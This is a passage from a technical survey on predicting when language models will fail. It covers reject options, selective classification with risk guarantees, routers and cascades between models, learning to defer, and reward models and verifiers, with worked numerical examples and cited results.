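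With c = 0.07, the rejector accepted 90.6% of outputs, and 5.1% of those were bad, compared with 11% of all outputs. The ordinary classifier with a threshold accepted about 64.4% at the same error rate. The researchers tested on 500 outputs at a time, of which about 55 were bad. On those figures, their rejector rejected about 47 outputs, 32 of them bad, while the ordinary classifier rejected about 178, 39 of them bad. A perfect rejector could have accepted 93.6% of outputs at a 5% error rate.

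If both methods had estimated the true probabilities, they would have made the same decisions, so the whole gap comes from imperfect training. The result is good evidence that training for one threshold can help when data is scarce, but weaker evidence of how much it helps. The study covers only one task and one predictor, and the ordinary classifier's threshold was set using half of each test set, a sample with fewer than thirty bad outputs.

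Apart from its built-in threshold, this rejector differs from an assessor mainly because it receives the predictor's answer. If the predictor always gives the same answer to the same input, that answer can be derived from the input and a copy of the predictor. But an assessor given only the input would have to reproduce the predictor's work to use the information in the answer.

### A separate estimate or a joint decision

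If the clerk in the office example becomes busier and a rejection costs 4 instead of 2, the manager lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 without changing the assessor. A rejector with a built-in threshold needs retraining for each new cost to keep its advantage. Chow's rule, which predates assessors, also separates the estimate from the decision by applying a threshold to a probability estimate.

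Joint training, where the predictor and rejector learn together, lacks this flexibility but has a different advantage. In sequential training, the predictor first learns to do well on every instance, including those the rejector will later reject. Suppose a small classifier can learn only one of two kinds of yes-or-no question and has to guess on the other. Kind X makes up 70% of the questions, and the classifier can learn to get 85% of them right. Kind Y makes up the other 30%, and it can learn to get 99% of them right. Someone training for accuracy will choose X, which gives 74.5% overall, compared with 64.7% for Y.

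With a rejector added, e = 10 and r = 2, the classifier trained on X answers X questions at an average loss of 1.5 and rejects Y questions at a loss of 2, for an overall average of 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.65. A classifier trained on Y would answer Y questions at an average loss of 0.1 and reject X questions, for an overall average of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.43. Joint training can find this better solution because it optimises the combined loss, whereas sequential training has already ruled it out by the time the rejector is added.

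Hendrickx and colleagues list the drawbacks of joint training. It requires an algorithm designed for the particular pair, usually takes more computation, and may require training everything again when the rejection rate changes. For text, joint training also requires judging the answers of every predictor it considers, and people can't check them all by hand. Mohri and colleagues fix the predictor for this reason. Someone who rents a language model over the internet can't retrain it, so sequential training is their only option.

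### Trading coverage against errors

Many users can't put a price on an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that has to decide when to hand control back to the driver. They prefer to let the user set a tolerable error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, in which the best strategy maximises coverage while keeping the selective risk at or below a target. Selective risk is the average loss on accepted instances. If g(i) is 1 when instance i is accepted and 0 otherwise, then

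coverage = E[g(i)] and selective risk = E[loss(i)·g(i)] / E[g(i)].

El-Yaniv and Wiener call the field selective classification and study how low the risk can go at each level of coverage. The accuracy-rejection curve plots the same trade-off with accuracy on accepted instances against the share rejected. To draw it, sort the instances by forecast and reject them one at a time, starting with the lowest. Take ten prompts with these forecasts and results:

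| Forecast | Result | Share rejected if this is the lowest forecast accepted | Accuracy on accepted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | success | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | success | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | success | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | failure | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | success | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | success | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.55 | failure | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | success | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | failure | 0.1 | 0.67 |
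| 0.10 | failure | 0 | 0.60 |

The curve starts at the model's accuracy with no prompts rejected, here 0.60, and by convention ends at 1 when all are rejected. Accuracy can fall in between. Rejecting two more prompts after the first four lowers it from 0.83 to 0.75, because the model succeeded on both and the failure with a forecast of 0.80 remains.

The predictably valid region is the largest share of prompts that a user can accept without exceeding a given error rate. At a tolerance of 20% it is 0.6, because the top six prompts include only one failure. At 10% it drops to 0.3. The area under the curve summarises all tolerances and is about 0.83 here, if straight lines join the points. A perfect ordering of the same results would give about 0.91, and a random one about 0.6. The area also rises with the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time would score about 0.9 even with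 an assessor that guesses at random, so the area is a poor measure of the assessor alone.

Pacchiardi and colleagues computed these measures for 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They paired each model with twelve simple assessors that used only the question's text. Most pairs were close to random or constant forecasts, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs had large valid regions at a required accuracy of 80%, but these regions shrank sharply at 90% and almost disappeared above 95%.

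The assessors' failure to find the language models' errors limited the valid regions and accounts for most of that drop. The best language model had an accuracy of about 75%, so with a perfect assessor, a user who required 80% accuracy could accept 94% of the questions (0.75/0.80). The user could still accept 83% at a required accuracy of 90%, and about 79% at 95%. The researchers offered these assessors as baselines for others to beat, so the results don't show how well a stronger assessor would do.

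### Putting a guarantee on a threshold

In the table above, the top three prompts all succeeded, but three successes are little evidence that the true error rate is low. Suppose the model failed on j of m accepted test instances. An upper bound b on its true error rate, with confidence 1 − δ, is the solution of

Σ C(m, i) bⁱ(1 − b)ᵐ⁻ⁱ = δ, with the sum running from i = 0 to j.

The left side is the probability of seeing j or fewer failures if the true failure rate is b. With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. For three prompts and 95% confidence, b is 0.63, so the results are still compatible with an error rate of 60%. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 299 accepted instances with no failures.

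The bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best may have picked one that did well by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv address this with an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk. It sorts labelled instances by confidence and computes the bound for a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold to accept more instances, and otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range, so m instances need about log₂ m steps. The algorithm divides δ equally among the steps, so the probability that any bound fails is at most δ.

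They tested it on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier alone was right 93.5% of the time. With a target error of 1%, the algorithm accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it guaranteed an error rate of 2% while accepting almost 60% of the images, counting an error when the right class was not among the classifier's five best guesses.

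The method works with any confidence score, including an assessor's forecast, as long as the assessor wasn't trained on the results used to set the threshold. A poor score still means lower coverage for the same error rate. For ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the classifier's highest class probability with a score based on how much its output varied when they switched off random parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error rate on the classifier's single best guess was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

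Conformal methods are another way to set a threshold from held-out data. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) describes a version for ordinary classifiers. For each possible label, the method measures how badly the label fits the new instance, counts the held-out instances that fit their true labels at least as badly, and divides that count by the number of held-out instances plus one. The largest result over all labels is the instance's credibility, and the classifier rejects instances with low credibility. The method requires a fixed list of labels, which free text doesn't have, and the credibility score alone doesn't limit the error rate among accepted instances.

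Conformal alignment avoids the list of labels by working with forecasts of success. Suppose someone has n held-out prompts with known results and m new ones. For any threshold t, the estimated share of failures among the new prompts above it is

[m/(n + 1)] × (1 + held-out failures with forecasts of at least t) / (new prompts with forecasts of at least t).

The method picks the lowest t at which this estimate is no higher than the target. If 14 of 999 held-out prompts are failures above t, and 300 of 1,000 new prompts are above t, the estimate is 15/300, or 5%. The user can then accept those 300 prompts, with an expected share of failures of at most 5%. This guarantee holds on average over repeated batches, so the share in a single batch may be higher. Selection with guaranteed risk instead gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of held-out data.

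Both guarantees require the new prompts to resemble the held-out ones statistically. Selection with guaranteed risk assumes independent draws from one distribution, and conformal alignment assumes that every ordering of the old and new prompts together is equally likely. A change in what users ask, or an update to the subject model, breaks either assumption. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers accepted prompts as a whole, so all 15 expected failures could be among 30 prompts on one topic, making half of those answers wrong.

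El-Yaniv and Wiener examined whether a classifier could guarantee zero errors and still answer some inputs. They assumed that the data contains no noise and that the correct rule is among a finite set of candidates. A learner can then keep every candidate that fits the training data and answer only where they all agree. It never errs, because the correct rule is always among those it keeps, and its guaranteed coverage (the share of inputs it answers) approaches 100% as the training data grows. With infinitely many candidates, the coverage guarantee disappears. Even for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line, a learner that must never err has to reject every input under some data distributions.

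### Rejecting because data is scarce

Chow's rule makes no distinction between aleatoric uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose a rejector that separates them. It turns an instance away when its expected regret is too high, where regret is the learned predictor's loss minus the loss of the best possible predictor, one that knows the true distribution. They show that the total expected loss splits into two parts,

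total uncertainty = aleatoric uncertainty + epistemic uncertainty,

and that the expected regret equals the epistemic part.

Their example fits a straight line to ten noisy points, most of them near x = 0. The noise there has a variance of 2.66, so a rejector that uses total uncertainty and a rejection cost of 2 will abstain at x = 0 however much data it receives. But the ten points already determine the line fairly well there, leaving an epistemic variance of very roughly 0.27. The new rejector, with a cutoff of 1, therefore makes a prediction.

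The same calculation applies to an assessor under the Brier score. Suppose it forecasts a 0.5 chance of success for each of two prompts. The subject model is known to succeed half the time on the first prompt. It either always succeeds or always fails on the second, and the assessor has no evidence about which. The expected Brier score is 0.25 for both. The regret is 0 for the first prompt, because nobody could forecast better, and 0.25 for the second, because someone who knew which outcome to expect would score 0.

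Total uncertainty is still the right quantity for deciding whether to use an answer. With e = 10 and r = 2, accepting the answer to either prompt has an expected loss of 5, compared with 2 for rejecting it, so the office should reject both. A rejector based on regret would accept the first and be wrong half the time. Regret is more useful for deciding what to test next. A few more results on prompts like the second could move its forecast close to 0 or 1, while further tests on the first would leave it at 0.5. Franc and Paplham develop the theory for predictors whose uncertainty follows from an explicit probability model. Estimating the epistemic part is harder for an assessor of language models.

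## Routers that choose a model

When the office in the previous section rejects a prompt, a clerk has to answer it. Many users can instead send the prompt to a different language model, and prices vary widely. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Opus at $75 per million output tokens (fragments of words) and Claude 3 Haiku at $1.25.

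A router decides which model receives each prompt. The user wants a good answer at a reasonable price, so predicting the probability of success is useful only if it leads to a better choice. Some routers never compute this probability.

### Two ways to build a router

Most routers have two parts, which Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, call a predictor and a selector. The predictor gives each model m a score p̂(m), an estimate of the probability that m will answer the prompt correctly. The selector picks the model with the highest score or, if price matters, the highest value of

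U(m) = (1 − λ)·p̂(m) − λ·c(m),

where c(m) is the rescaled cost of calling the model and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on cost. Suppose a small model has a forecast of 0.70 and a cost of 0.1, and a large one has 0.80 and 0.9. At λ = 0.1 the large model wins narrowly, by 0.63 to 0.62. At λ = 0.2 the small one wins by 0.54 to 0.46.

A router of this kind combines a set of assessors with a decision rule. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that assessors can be used for routing in this way, but that many routers learn to choose a model directly, without estimating each model's probability of success separately.

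Ong and colleagues trained a router to choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. The router estimates the probability that people would prefer the strong model's answer to the weak model's, and calls the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold α. The training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Filtering left about 65,000 votes on 64 models, with very few for any particular pair, so the researchers grouped the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak.

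One version of the router gives each model a hidden quality score δ on each prompt i and sets

P(strong wins) = σ(δ(strong, i) − δ(weak, i)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change any forecast. This means you can't tell from the votes whether both answers were good or both were bad, even when the vote is a tie.

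The researchers tested their routers on GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, a much cheaper open model. The best router on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions graded by a language model, was trained on Arena votes and about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. It closed half the gap between the two models while sending 13.4% of prompts to GPT-4, compared with 49% for random routing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, routers trained only on Arena votes did about as well as random routing. They had to send about 50% of questions to GPT-4 to close half the gap, and adding about 1,500 labelled MMLU questions to their training data reduced that share to 35%.

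The paper describes these half-way points as 95% of GPT-4's quality on MT Bench and 92% on MMLU. Those percentages make the router's contribution look larger than it is, because the same figures imply that Mixtral alone reaches about 89% and 85%.

### Choosing between two bad models

Suppose models A and B cost the same and would succeed on a prompt with probabilities 0.05 and 0.10. A router should pick B, although B will fail nine times in ten. At the office's cost of 10 per error, using B's answer costs 9 on average, while rejecting the prompt costs 2, so an assessor with a reject option would send the prompt to neither model.

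Now suppose the predictor overestimates both probabilities by 0.8.

| | Model A | Model B | Router | Assessor with a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.05 | 0.10 | picks B | rejects both |
| Forsecasts 0.8 too high | 0.85 | 0.90 | picks B | accepts B |

The error adds (1 − λ) × 0.8 to the value of both models, so it doesn't change the router's choice at any λ. But the office now accepts an answer with a 90% chance of being wrong. A router can therefore choose perfectly between models using forecasts that are useless for deciding when to reject an answer.

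Researchers usually evaluate routers and assessors with different measures. Lu and colleagues score routers by concordance, which is how often the router scores a model that answered a prompt correctly above one that answered the same prompt incorrectly, with ties counting half. Concordance compares models on the same prompt, whereas an assessor's AUROC compares prompts for the same model.

A router can have perfect concordance and an AUROC no better than chance. Suppose model B succeeds on every prompt where model A succeeds, and on some others. A router that always forecasts 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B has a concordance of 1, but its AUROC for B is 0.5 because it gives B's successes and failures the same forecast. Conversely, an assessor that learns only which prompts are hard for every model could have a high AUROC for each model, but its concordance would be 0.5 because it would give all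 the models the same forecast on any given prompt.

### Cascades

A cascade calls a cheap model first, then decides whether to call another based on the answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built one from commercial models in *FrugalGPT*. A scoring function takes the prompt and the answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. The cascade returns the answer if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise calls the next model. The scoring function was DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to recognise correct answers. It is a reactive predictor because it uses the model's answer. An optimiser chose the list of models and the thresholds to maximise accuracy within a budget.

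One task was to read a financial headline and decide which way the price of gold was moving. The optimiser chose to call GPT-J first, then J1-Large, then GPT-4. The cascade kept GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96 and J1-Large's if it scored above 0.37. It cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. The gain in accuracy was possible because on about 6% of the headlines GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model such as GPT-J was right. The second threshold is probably so low because the next step was an expensive call to GPT-4. Because this threshold reflects the budget, a score above it doesn't show that an answer is trustworthy.

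A cascade pays twice when the cheap model fails. If the cheap call costs k₁, the expensive one costs k₂, and the cascade escalates a share s of prompts, the average cost is k₁ + s·k₂. This is less than k₂ only if

s < 1 − k₁/k₂.

If the small model costs a fifth as much as the large one, a cascade costs more than always using the large model once it escalates more than 80% of prompts. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) argues that this makes cascades a poor fit for strict budgets, since small models often fail on complex tasks. Later designs changed how the cascade judges an answer, but they still waste the first call when they escalate. AutoMix has the small model check its own work, and Agreement-Based Cascading escalates when several answers disagree, which needs no training.

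An assessor could avoid some of that waste. As in the office with a perfect check, calling the cheap model first saves money only if the probability that the cascade will keep its answer exceeds k₁/k₂, which is 0.2 in the example.

### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a predictor can hand an instance to an expert, which may be a person or a stronger model. In the office example, the clerk was always right, so the loss from a rejection was the same for every prompt. If the clerk also makes mistakes, the expected loss from handing over a prompt is higher for questions the clerk finds hard.

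Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues derived the best rule for a two-model cascade in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). Let an error cost 1 and a call to the second model cost c. If the models succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, keeping the first answer costs 1 − p₁ on average, and deferring costs 1 − p₂ + c. Deferring is better when

p₂ − p₁ > c.

If the second model never errs, p₂ is 1 and the rule becomes 1 − p₁ > c, which is Chow's rule again.

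Most simple cascades use only the first model's confidence and defer to the second model when it is low. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the first and second models are correct on a given instance. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this rule works as well as the best one if p₁ and p₁ − p₂ rank instances in the same order. This happens, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every instance. The result doesn't require either model to have a particular level of accuracy, which helps explain why such a crude rule often does well.

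The rule fails when the second model's reliability varies in the wrong way. For example, the prompts might be of three kinds in equal numbers, and the second model might specialise in medicine.

| Prompts | First model | Second model | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Legal | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Unreliably marked | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The first model alone answers 40% of the prompts correctly. Deferring only the medical prompts to the second model raises this to 51.7%. A confidence rule first defers the prompts that are marked unreliably, which doesn't improve accuracy, and then the legal prompts, which lowers it to 36.7%. It defers the medical prompts last. Every prompt then incurs the cost of the second model, and accuracy is 48.3%.

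To do better, a cascade needs an estimate of p₂ − p₁ that doesn't require running the second model. Jitkrittum and colleagues ran both models on held-out data and labeled each instance 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. They trained a small neural network to predict this label from the first model's class probabilities. The cascade defers when the prediction exceeds c.

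They tested such trained rules on image classifiers in three situations. In the first, the second model was a dog specialist, trained on all the dog photographs but as few as 2% of the others. In the second, some classes had random labels. In the third, some classes were rare in the training data but as common as the rest in the test data. In all three, the trained rules gave higher accuracy than deferring by confidence for the same share of deferred images. They gained little or nothing when the second model was a generalist and there was no label noise or shift between training and test data.

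A trained rule has no advantage if the second model's errors are unpredictable. Its best estimate of p₂ is then the average, a constant, so the choice of model depends only on the first model's confidence. A trained rule can also overfit. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the other photographs, its strengths were harder to predict, and one rule did well on its training data but failed to generalise, even though its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. The researchers left language models to later work. An assessor for the second model would be a natural way to estimate p₂ for language models, since it needs only the prompt.

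### How close routers come to the best choice

Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. They tried each method with up to six encoders, models that turn a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. One of the simplest methods, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), finds the training prompts whose embeddings are most similar to the new prompt's and averages each model's results on them. The table gives accuracy averaged over encoders, ignoring cost. A prompt counts as hard if the number of models that answered it correctly is at most three or 30% of the pool, whichever is larger.

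| Benchmark | kNN | Best method | Hard prompts | Hard prompts' share of the gap to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 80.39% | 80.39% | 13.2% | 64.1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 68.36% | 68.38% | 14.0% | 64.8% |
| EmbedLLM | 67.16% | 67.51% | 43.2% | 80.7% |
| R2-Bench | 82.08% | 82.12% | 16.0% | 68.0% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 86.78% | 86.85% | 8.5% | 53.3% |

kNN was never more than 0.35 points behind the best method. Yet even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, an imaginary router that picks a correct model whenever there is one. The methods had mostly learned which models are strong on average. They chose the strongest models about as often on hard prompts as on the rest, although the correct answers to hard prompts came from models across the pool. Two leading routers could disagree on as many as 70% of prompts and still finish within about half a point of each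 other, because each gained roughly as many correct answers from the disagreements as it lost.

The researchers increased the training set for nine models from 23,027 prompts to 302,371, used a larger encoder and fine-tuned it. Eight routers improved by 1.24 points on average, to 69.38% accuracy. kNN reached the same accuracy with the extra data and the larger encoder, without fine-tuning.

Some of the gap between routers and the oracle may be impossible for any router to close. If nine models guess independently at a yes-or-no question, at least one will be right 99.8% of the time, but no router can beat 50%. Lu and colleagues checked for this by running the models ten times on each prompt and taking the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained, so luck that varies between runs explains little of it. The check doesn't detect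 lucky guesses that a model repeats on every run, and a router may have no way to predict those from the prompt.

Other comparisons found similar results. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yang Li, which found that a well-tuned kNN router matched more elaborate ones. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), with over 400,000 instances from 21 datasets and 33 models, found that several recent methods, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. It also found that adding models to the pool brought limited gains. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) found that the best routers scored a few points above the best single model but roughly twenty points below the oracle.

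These results are discouraging for predicting from the prompt alone which model will succeed where others fail, but less so for predicting failure. Much of the data-wrangling assessor's usefulness, for example, comes from detecting difficulty that the models share, which concordance doesn't measure. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers need evidence from an attempt, such as part of an answer or the model's confidence in a first try. That would make routing more like a cascade, and some compute would go to running models that the router doesn't end up choosing.

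### Adding the option to abstain

A router that must always choose a model has no good move when every model is likely to fail. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, add abstention as a third action. They split the weak model's expected loss into the aleatoric and epistemic parts described earlier, which they call irreducible and reducible. If consulting a stronger source costs α and abstaining costs β, the three actions cost

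- irreducible + reducible loss, for using the weak model
- irreducible loss + α, for routing
- β, for abstaining.

The router chooses the cheapest option. To estimate the two parts, it needs several independent labels for each instance in a calibration set. It groups instances for which the weak model makes similar predictions, then examines how the labels vary within each instance and between instances in the same group.

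Suppose the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for every instance in two bins. In the first bin, human annotators split evenly on each instance, so the expected Brier loss of 0.25 is all irreducible. In the second, annotators are unanimous on each instance, with "yes" for half the instances and "no" for the rest, so the same loss is all reducible. If the penalty is α = 0.05 for routing and β = 0.20 for abstaining, the router should abstain in the first bin, for a loss of 0.20, and route in the second, for a loss of 0.05. A rule based on the weak model's confidence would choose the same action in both bins.

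The advantage was clear on synthetic data. It largely disappeared on three real datasets with disagreement among annotators, one of images and two of sentence pairs, once the researchers had calibrated the weak model. The two kinds of loss tended to rise and fall together on those datasets, so total uncertainty was nearly as good a guide. A conventional router trained to predict the reducible loss matched or beat the decomposition method on some datasets. It did worse when the researchers changed the loss without retraining the router, whereas the decomposition method adapted.

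The third action was more useful. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the three-way router had a lower total cost than routers that could only predict or route, or only predict or abstain. The stronger source in these experiments was the distribution of the annotators' own labels, which is the best possible predictor by construction. A real expensive model would make errors, and free text rarely comes with several independent labels.

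### The GPT-5 router

The most widely used router so far was probably the one OpenAI put into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Its training signals included measured correctness, how often users switched models and which responses they preferred. Of these, only correctness is the kind of success an assessor predicts, since the other two reflect what users liked, as in RouteLLM.

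According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the router before the launch as a remedy for a confusing list of models. The month after the launch, OpenAI began testing a router with a different purpose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch to a reasoning model, or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such cases, when a conversation became sensitive or emotional (quoted in Willison, 2025). That choice depended more on the subject and the care it required than on whether the default model would answer correctly.

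On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, ChatGPT Go. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts more weight on users' expectation of quick answers. Both explanations are compatible with the router having judged difficulty well. In the formula for U(m), waiting time and computing costs both count against the reasoning model, so a large enough λ makes the fast model the right choice even when it is less likely to be correct.

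OpenAI had planned to merge the fast and reasoning abilities into a single model. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported that OpenAI would remove both GPT-5 models that the original router used from ChatGPT, starting on 13 February 2026.

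## Reward models and verifiers that judge the answer

An assessor that sees only the prompt has to allow for every answer the model might write. A judge that waits has one answer to consider, and some wrong answers are easy to spot. The product of 347 and 86 must end in 2, so an answer ending in 5 is wrong, however good the model usually is at multiplication. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues express the difference by adding the output o to the predictor's inputs. Leaving out the user, the judge then estimates

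p(v = 1 | i, o, s),

the probability that answer o, which model s gave to instance i, is a success. Reward models and verifiers both read the answer, but only a verifier learns to estimate this probability.

### What preferences leave out

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for better answers. Most papers write it r(x, y). With i for the prompt and o for the answer, it becomes r(i, o). The training data usually consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, which comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry:

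P(o₁ preferred to o₂ | i) = exp(r(i, o₁)) / [exp(r(i, o₁)) + exp(r(i, o₂))].

Training minimises the average over all pairs of

log(1 + exp[r(i, rejected) − r(i, chosen)]).

Now add to every reward some function b(i) that depends on the prompt alone. The difference inside the loss becomes

[r(i, rejected) + b(i)] − [r(i, chosen) + b(i)] = r(i, rejected) − r(i, chosen),

so the loss doesn't change, and the training data gives no reason to prefer one b(i) to another.

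Suppose a language model gives two correct translations of a sentence, one more fluent than the other, and two wrong answers to a multiplication problem, one closer than the other. A reward model could score the translations 2 and 1, and the multiplication answers 2 and 1 as well. It could also score the multiplication answers −3 and −4. The loss on each pair is 0.31 either way, but only the second option lets us tell from the scores that the multiplication failed.

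In practice a reward model has a particular b(i), because one network scores all prompts. A flaw that lowers the reward on one prompt, such as breaking off halfway, may lower it on others too. The rewards may therefore carry some information about which prompts will fail, but apparently not much. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to predict which prompts three small language models would get right during training. Its AUROC was 0.54, 0.63 and 0.69 for the three models, while their own predictor, also called V0, reached between 0.88 and 0.91. V0 had the advantage of seeing each model's earlier results on other prompts, and even a simple nearest-neighbour method given such results beat the reward model, with an AUROC of 0.75 or more.

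### How often reward models pick the right answer

RewardBench 2 tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. In most of its domains, the judge must give the highest reward to the one right answer among four, so random choice scores 25%. The table compares the best model tested, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model instructed to act as a judge.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
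|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

These scores date from 2025. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test judges, but leaves out the domain whose questions have several right answers.

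Every part of the score compares answers to the same prompt, so adding any prompt-specific constant b(i) to the rewards would leave it unchanged. A judge is also never given four answers that are all wrong. An average of 84.1 is therefore good evidence that a reward model can choose between answers, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell when all of them are bad.

The scores do predict how well a reward model chooses among answers. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each of many prompts and let 113 reward models pick the best. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the answers it picked. But when reward models were used to train language models, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that higher scores on an older benchmark, the original RewardBench, were associated with worse results among the top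 reward models.

### Verifiers and the gain from seeing the answer

To build a verifier, developers collect a model's answers to questions with known solutions, label each answer right or wrong, and train the verifier to predict the label. Because each label applies to a single answer, the training loss depends on the probability the verifier gives that answer. On a topic where half the answers are wrong, a verifier that gives every answer 0.9 has a higher loss than one that gives every answer 0.5. Verifiers became prominent in mathematics, where Cobbe and colleagues (2021) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) used them to rank several attempts at a problem, according to *Routing to the Expert* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). The scoring function in the FrugalGPT cascade was also a verifier.

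A verifier is a reactive assessor. Both learn from test results, and the laws of probability connect their estimates:

p(v = 1 | i, s) = Σ P(o | i, s) · p(v = 1 | i, o, s), summed over all possible answers o.

The correct probability of success before the model answers is the average of the correct probabilities after it answers, weighted by how likely the model is to give each answer. Averaging a preference-trained reward in the same way gives an average reward that still includes the arbitrary term b(i).

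Take a prompt on which the model succeeds with probability 0.6. Half of its answers are of a kind that is right with probability 0.9, and half are of a kind that is right with probability 0.3. Before the answer, the best forecast is 0.6, with an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After the answer, it is 0.9 or 0.3, and the expected score is

0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.15.

The later forecast is 0.3 above or below the average, so its variance is 0.09, which equals the gain. The gain would be the full 0.24 if the judge could recognise every mistake, and zero if it gave the same forecast whatever the answer.

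Judging the answer requires running the model first. In the office example, where a mistake costs 10 and a rejection costs 2, rejecting this prompt before running the model costs 2. If the office runs the model first, it uses the better kind of answer, at an expected cost of 1, and rejects the worse kind, at a cost of 2. The average is 1.5, so waiting for the answer is worthwhile only if the run and the check together cost less than 0.5.

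Process reward models judge a solution partway through by scoring each step. Some estimate whether the step is correct, and others estimate the probability that the solution will end up right given the steps so far. That probability is the assessor's forecast before any steps are written and the verifier's once all of them are. In between, it equals the average of its possible values after the next step, weighted by their likelihood. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) applies the same relation to agents and measures an action by how much it changes the probability of success. The two kinds of process reward model can disagree about a step that is correct but doesn't change this probability, such as one that only restates the question.

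### The value of a prompt

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to give answers that did better than expected. Researchers call the expected reward the value of the prompt. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the probability of a right answer, p(v = 1 | i, s), which is what an assessor estimates. Training uses the advantage, which is the reward minus the value. On a prompt with a value of 0.9, a right answer has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.9.

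PPO, an established training method, estimates the value with a separate value model, which needs constant retraining because the language model keeps changing. GRPO, a newer method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and averages their rewards, which gives a noisy estimate when the group is small. V0 takes a list of prompts the language model has already tried, with the results, and predicts its chance of success on a new prompt. When the language model changes, V0 needs a new list but no retraining. The list serves the same purpose as the profile π in the original proposal for assessors, and V0 is effectively an assessor. In the first pass through the training data, its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.89, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for a conventional value model. Over the whole of training, the conventional model's AUROC came close to V0's for one of the three language models.

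V0's training includes a Bradley-Terry loss, but on pairs of prompts, one that the language model got right and one that it got wrong. Here a constant added to all of one language model's scores cancels out, while differences in difficulty between prompts remain. Whatever the two sides of a comparison share drops out of the loss:

| Pairs compared | What the loss can't detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
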